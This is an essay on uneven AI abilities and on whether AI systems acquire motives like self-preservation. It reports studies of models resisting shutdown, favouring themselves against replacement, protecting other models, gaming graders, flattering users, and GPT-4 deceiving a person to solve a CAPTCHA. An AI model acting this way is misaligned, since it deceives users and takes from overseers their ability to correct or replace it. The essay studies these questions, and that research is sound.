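Leike and Hutter proved a related result without averaging. In the class of all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some. They take a point at which the two agents act differently, say where one presses a left button and the other a right button. They then construct an environment that leads to this point and gives rewards forever after if the agent presses left, but none if it presses right. So there is always some environment where a particular person does better than a particular machine, though it may be as pointless as this one.

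### Human problems as a subset

Griffiths himself gave an argument against a permanent human advantage in 2020, when he described human problems as a subset of those that machines could face. That description allows for a machine that solves every human problem better than people do, so it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI will always be worse in some ways.

One reply is that developers may have little reason to build such a machine. Griffiths describes a person as a self-contained system that works in real time, carries its own power supply and performs a wide range of tasks. Each is an engineering challenge, but engineers can usually get a job done without meeting all of them at once. A company that wants a translation system doesn't need it to run on 20 watts or learn from only 50 million words. Some human advantages could therefore last a long time, but they would depend on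 costs and incentives, which can change.

Whether a machine is superhuman also depends on whether the task includes human limits. People still learn a language from far less text than machines need, so they are ahead if the task is to learn from that amount. If the task is to write a good letter, the amount of text the writer learned from is irrelevant, and a machine can do better without the human skill of learning from so little. Griffiths's "flavour" of intelligence can survive in tasks that include human limits, even if machines produce better results everywhere. He concludes that people are unique among intelligent systems because they are animals, which does not imply that they are superior.

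### Do animals face more pressure to be general?

In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a reason to expect language models to have uneven abilities. Animals have to handle many tasks while competing with rivals, and in his account failing at any of those tasks means death. A language model that fails to count the letters in "strawberry" faces no comparable consequence. He therefore expects evolution to push animals toward general ability much more strongly than training pushes models.

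The argument is plausible for problems that threaten an animal's life, but an animal can be bad at other problems and still survive. A nutcracker, for example, does not die because it forgets which coloured spot it saw. Natural selection favours animals with no fatal weakness in their own niche, which is a narrower requirement than general intelligence. The evidence for a general factor in animals is also modest.

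Language models also face more varied demands than Karpathy's contrast suggests. Their training text covers almost every subject people write about, and customers complain about failures. Karpathy himself says commercial pressure now shapes the models. If his explanation is right, models' abilities should become more even as developers train them on more kinds of task, but models should stay weak at tasks that nobody rewards.

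### Test results from late 2026

A weakness in AI models can disappear quickly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. People could solve all of the environments, while the leading models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*). By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

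The two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra show that even one model may not have a single level of ability on one test. Burnell and colleagues note that a result depends on the harness, the software around a model that supplies instructions and tools. They say that crediting the model with a gain that came from the harness is like deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because that is what people will use.

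Progress on paid work has also been fast, but from a low start. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. *Remote Labor Index*, the October 2025 paper by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that introduced it, reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which means its work was still worse than a professional's on most projects.

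Physical tasks remain difficult for systems that learned mainly from text, though less so than one might expect. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, also from November 2026, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks with a simulated humanoid.

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI systems have done what no person had managed. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the machine-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The following month OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts regards as the two big open problems in optimisation. She discusses both in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

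These results fit the description of strange intelligence well. Systems that can settle questions that whole research fields could not still fall short on most freelance projects. But the figures come from several models, some unreleased, so they do not describe any one system. The percentages are also not on a common scale. Scores of 79% on ARC-AGI-3 and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index may reflect the difficulty of the two tests as much as the strengths of the model.

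The results also count against assuming that a present weakness is permanent. In March, people could solve everything in ARC-AGI-3 and machines almost nothing, which could have been taken as evidence of a deep human advantage. Eight months later, most of that gap had closed. The remaining weaknesses may be harder to overcome, but their existence now is little evidence that they will last.

### Several meanings of "superhuman"

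Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several different comparisons.

| What the machine beats | At what | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The best person | One task | True of chess for decades, and now of some research problems |
| A typical adult | Each of ten broad faculties | Unknown, because some faculties lack good tests |
| People in general, by a wide margin | Virtually all domains of interest | Not shown, and most freelance projects are still counterexamples for public models |
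| Humanity's combined ability | Intellectual work as a whole | Not shown, and hard to test |

Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. The last row is hard to test because people do most of their difficult work in groups and build on what earlier generations knew. A machine that proves a result a whole field had failed to prove for decades does exceed a collective effort, but only on one problem, and it learned from that field's publications.

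Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to calling AI "superhuman" on the grounds that the word erases what is most important about being human. This is a fair warning against treating test scores as a measure of a person's worth. The comparisons in the table are still meaningful, since each could turn out to be true or false.

### What uneven ability means for risk

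A system does not have to be better than people at everything to do great harm. Desmond and Haslam mention that a virus stopped much of the world's travel in 2020 without any notion of what humans are. A machine that excelled at breaking into computers could be dangerous even if it could not fold a shirt.

An AI's weaknesses offer protection only when a harmful plan requires the abilities it lacks and nobody else can supply them. Schneider gives the example of GPT-4, which hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, and told the person that it was visually impaired. A malicious user could likewise supply the judgement or manual skill that a model lacks.

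The same holds for the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design even better ones. But this reasoning relies only on the ability to design machines, so a system that was superb at AI research and mediocre at poetry might start the same process, as long as the research did not require any of its weaker abilities.

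A model can also be dangerous even if it often fails. Suppose it succeeds at a task 41.3% of the time. If its attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in three attempts about 80% of the time (1 − 0.587³ ≈ 0.80). The real figure would usually be lower, because a model's repeated attempts often fail for the same reason. Even so, a model that is too unreliable for a hospital, where every failure matters, could still be useful to an attacker who can retry without penalty and needs only one success.

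Success on one test does not show that an AI system will succeed on another. Schneider reports that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. An employer can assume that a person with that score can count the letters in a word, because the two abilities go together in people, but can't assume the same of a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the point to sceptics as well, arguing that one absurd mistake does not show that a system lacks ability elsewhere, just as optical illusions do not show that people are stupid. The mistake still matters to anyone who needs that task done. Burnell and colleagues therefore say that tests of cognitive ability cannot replace tests of the work a system will do.

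Rules that apply only once AI reaches "human level" could therefore take effect too late. Schneider warns that if people treat human-like AGI as a necessary step towards superintelligence, they may overlook systems that have more uneven abilities but are already powerful. Separate limits for separate abilities, such as finding security flaws or designing pathogens, would be safer. Developers who rely on a weakness to keep a system safe would also need to test for it again in each new model, because weaknesses can disappear quickly. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months.

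## Whether AI systems acquire the motives of evolved animals

The harm a capable AI system might do depends on its goals as well as its abilities. Natural selection gave animals both motives and the ability to solve problems. A nutcracker's memory for seeds would be useless if the bird never felt hungry. Fear keeps animals away from predators, status can bring mates, and care for kin protects relatives who carry many of the same genes. Because people have all these motives, they can easily assume that any intelligent system would have them too.

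### The argument that dominance is an evolved drive

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun challenged this assumption in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. Pinker makes much the same case in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*.

1. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply the goals.
2. In animals, natural selection supplied them by favouring individuals that tried to survive and reproduce.
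3. The urge to dominate is one of these evolved goals, found where it helped.
4. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection.
5. So an AI system need not have an urge to dominate, however intelligent it is.

A chess program illustrates the first premise, because it will use the same skill to lose if a programmer reverses its scoring. For the third premise, Zador and LeCun compare male and female elephants. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. A difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain this. A few such cases are enough to show that intelligence does not always bring a drive to dominate.

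The conclusion is only that AI need not have this drive. Zador and LeCun go further and predict that robots will remain under human command even in the worst case. That would follow only if natural selection were the sole source of resistance to human control. But a machine might also resist because doing so helps with some other task, because it imitates people, or because its training rewarded similar behaviour.

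### Survival as a means to other goals

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," as quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

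Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90% to 100%, so the robot has a reason to disable it even without a fear of death. But suppose the robot also gives weight to people's wishes, and overriding them counts as a loss of 0.2 coffees. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.8 coffees and leaving it alone is worth 0.9, so the robot leaves it alone.

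*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this objection more generally. Survival may help with one goal and conflict with others, so predicting what an agent will do requires assumptions about all its goals and how much weight it gives each. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would frustrate many goals. An agent may also prefer to carry on only until someone asks it to stop. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which drops what it has found on a walk when he tells it to.

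Pinker thinks that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so a brilliant machine would not flood a town just to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. This is hard to reconcile with his first premise, that being smart is not the same as wanting something. If that premise is right, a machine could understand that people don't want a flood and still not care.

The best-known evidence on whether AI systems resist shutdown comes from *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a study of 13 models over more than 100,000 trials. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave the models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's prompt told them to allow shutdown,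 the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when an instruction put shutdown above everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* supports a simpler explanation for this behaviour than a survival instinct. Its researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. It stopped resisting when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Thorstad reports that resistance also vanished when the researchers told three models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, although an animal afraid of death should have resisted harder. These results favour a narrow version of Omohundro's account, in which a model avoids shutdown to complete an assigned task, over a general drive to survive.

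### Imitating human motives

Language models learn from text in which people fear death, defend their jobs and protect their friends, and fictional computers often do the same. Models reproduce some human reasoning errors, so they might reproduce these motives too.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of text by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying only the text about AI in their training data. The added text made up about 1% of that data. The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each offering an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. The added text covered the situations in some of these questions but not in others.

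| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the extra text | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so a score of 45% is weak evidence of a motive. The fall to 9% is much stronger evidence that text shapes behaviour. Much of this effect survived further training. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with extra good examples still scored 9%, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. But the model with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after this training, so bad examples don't simply produce bad motives. The study supports imitation as the explanation, although it varied stories about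 AI, not descriptions of human drives.

Choosing an answer is also easier than keeping up a behaviour throughout a conversation. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on answers that treated the models' continued operation as worth preserving, then tested them in 36 new scenarios of up to eight turns. The models argued most strongly for their own preservation when the training answers had given them a personal stake in it. Imitation can therefore produce this behaviour, but the researchers had deliberately put it in the training data.

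*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 existing models. Each model decided 1,000 times whether to replace one AI system with another that had slightly better test scores. It made every decision twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The measure of bias was how often a model favoured its own system in both roles. Most models did this more than 40% of the time. A model answering at random would do it 25% of the time, but would favour the other system in both roles just as often, which was extremely rare among the models tested.

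| Model | Score on hard science questions | Favoured itself in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 35.4% | 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 90.3% | 61.3% |

The rates did not depend on general ability, which fits the view that intelligence and motive are separate. Role-play could explain much of the bias, since a model may simply argue for the side it is given. For one Qwen model, telling it to put the company's interests before its own cut the rate from 76.6% to 48.3%. When models judged the same cases as outsiders, they mostly sided with the replacement, at least where the improvement was large. The bias therefore came mainly from the role of the system facing replacement. Migliarini and colleagues say they measured choices, not the motives behind them. Even Claude's low rate may not reflect good judgement, because in a test with real products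 it often accepted replacement by models with lower scores.

Some models also protect other models. Natural selection can explain why an animal protects relatives, but a language model has no genes to pass on. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that the University of California researchers who studied this behaviour suggested that models had learned it from human data, which includes many examples of people protecting loved ones. It also reports that the researchers' prompts did not stress any goal. In a Google DeepMind study, by contrast, self-preserving behaviour fell to almost nothing when the prompts did not stress a goal. Imitation is therefore a more likely explanation than task completion for protecting other models, but a proper test would have to vary the training text, as Tice and colleagues did.

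### Guessing how a task is scored

Karpathy expects language models to have different motives from animals because different pressures shaped them.

| System | Pressure | Tendency he expects |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Staying alive in a dangerous world | Self-preservation |
| Animals | Natural selection | Seeking power, status and mates; fear and anger |
| Animals | Living in groups | Bonds, coalitions and feuds |
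| Language models | Predicting human text | Imitating whatever kind of text the situation calls for |
| Language models | Reinforcement learning on tasks | An urge to guess what the task rewards |
| Language models | Product tests that favour what keeps users coming back | Craving approval, and so flattery |

OpenAI has evidence of an urge to guess whether and how one is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of answers in which o3 reasoned that it might be taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Reasoning about scoring and oversight in general also increased, even in a test where the total length of the reasoning barely changed. Such reasoning is rare in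 ordinary use, appearing in about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies in one sample. *Models May Behave Differently in Graded Episodes* questions OpenAI's interpretation of the transcripts.

A model could write about how its work is scored without this affecting what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore changed what o3 believed about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the second copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finishing the task. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

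| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions had learned from the same human text, so imitation alone can't explain why the later one was so much more sensitive to the grader. In coding tests, the model also sided more with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning strengthened a tendency to pursue whatever the grader rewards. Evolution similarly gave animals a taste for sugar rather than a wish for descendants. The experiment can't show whether o3 sought reward for its own sake or for some further purpose, and the results may not hold for the released model, which had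 safety training.

In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that AI agents in a security evaluation seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation was scored.

### Flattery and user approval

Karpathy's other prediction also has support. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, one conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship. The Decoder reports that users consistently preferred such models, so companies competing for users have a reason to keep the flattery.

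Training on people's judgements can turn a mild preference for flattery into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to the judgements themselves, which optimisation then amplifies. In an idealised version of this training,

odds of flattery after = odds before × (odds that people prefer it)^k,

where k is larger the harder the developer optimises for approval. Suppose a model flatters 20% of the time and people prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. With k = 1, the model will flatter 27% of the time. With k = 5 the figure is about 65%, and with k = 10 it is about 94%.

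Besides approval, imitation of human text also seems to be a cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of models from five families, before and after instruction tuning and related training. Even the versions trained only to predict text shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and they shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user objected to an answer without giving a reason, these versions largely kept it, while every version with later training gave way more often. Deference to experts therefore probably comes from imitating human text, while later training seems to make models give in to displeased users.

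### Breeding AI or letting it evolve

The premise that AI did not evolve is also open to question, because AI development roughly meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Models differ, developers build on the successful ones, and new models inherit much of their design and data. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that such selection will favour selfish AI. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that the result depends on who does the selecting. People have bred many animals to be docile, and they can select AI systems for obedience in the same way.

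Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. If AI systems could copy themselves freely, those that avoided deletion would become more common whatever their designers wanted, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Selection would then favour self-preservation directly, and Zador and LeCun's argument would no longer apply. Breeding is safer but can also go wrong. For example, systems can learn to flatter when developers select for approval instead of for what helps the user.

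An ecosystem of this kind would require AI systems that can copy themselves and keep running without human help. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could make AI hard to control. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. The review rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence supports it but has serious weaknesses, not that it is unlikely. It covered only models released up to mid-2025, so its ratings may no longer hold for the strongest systems.
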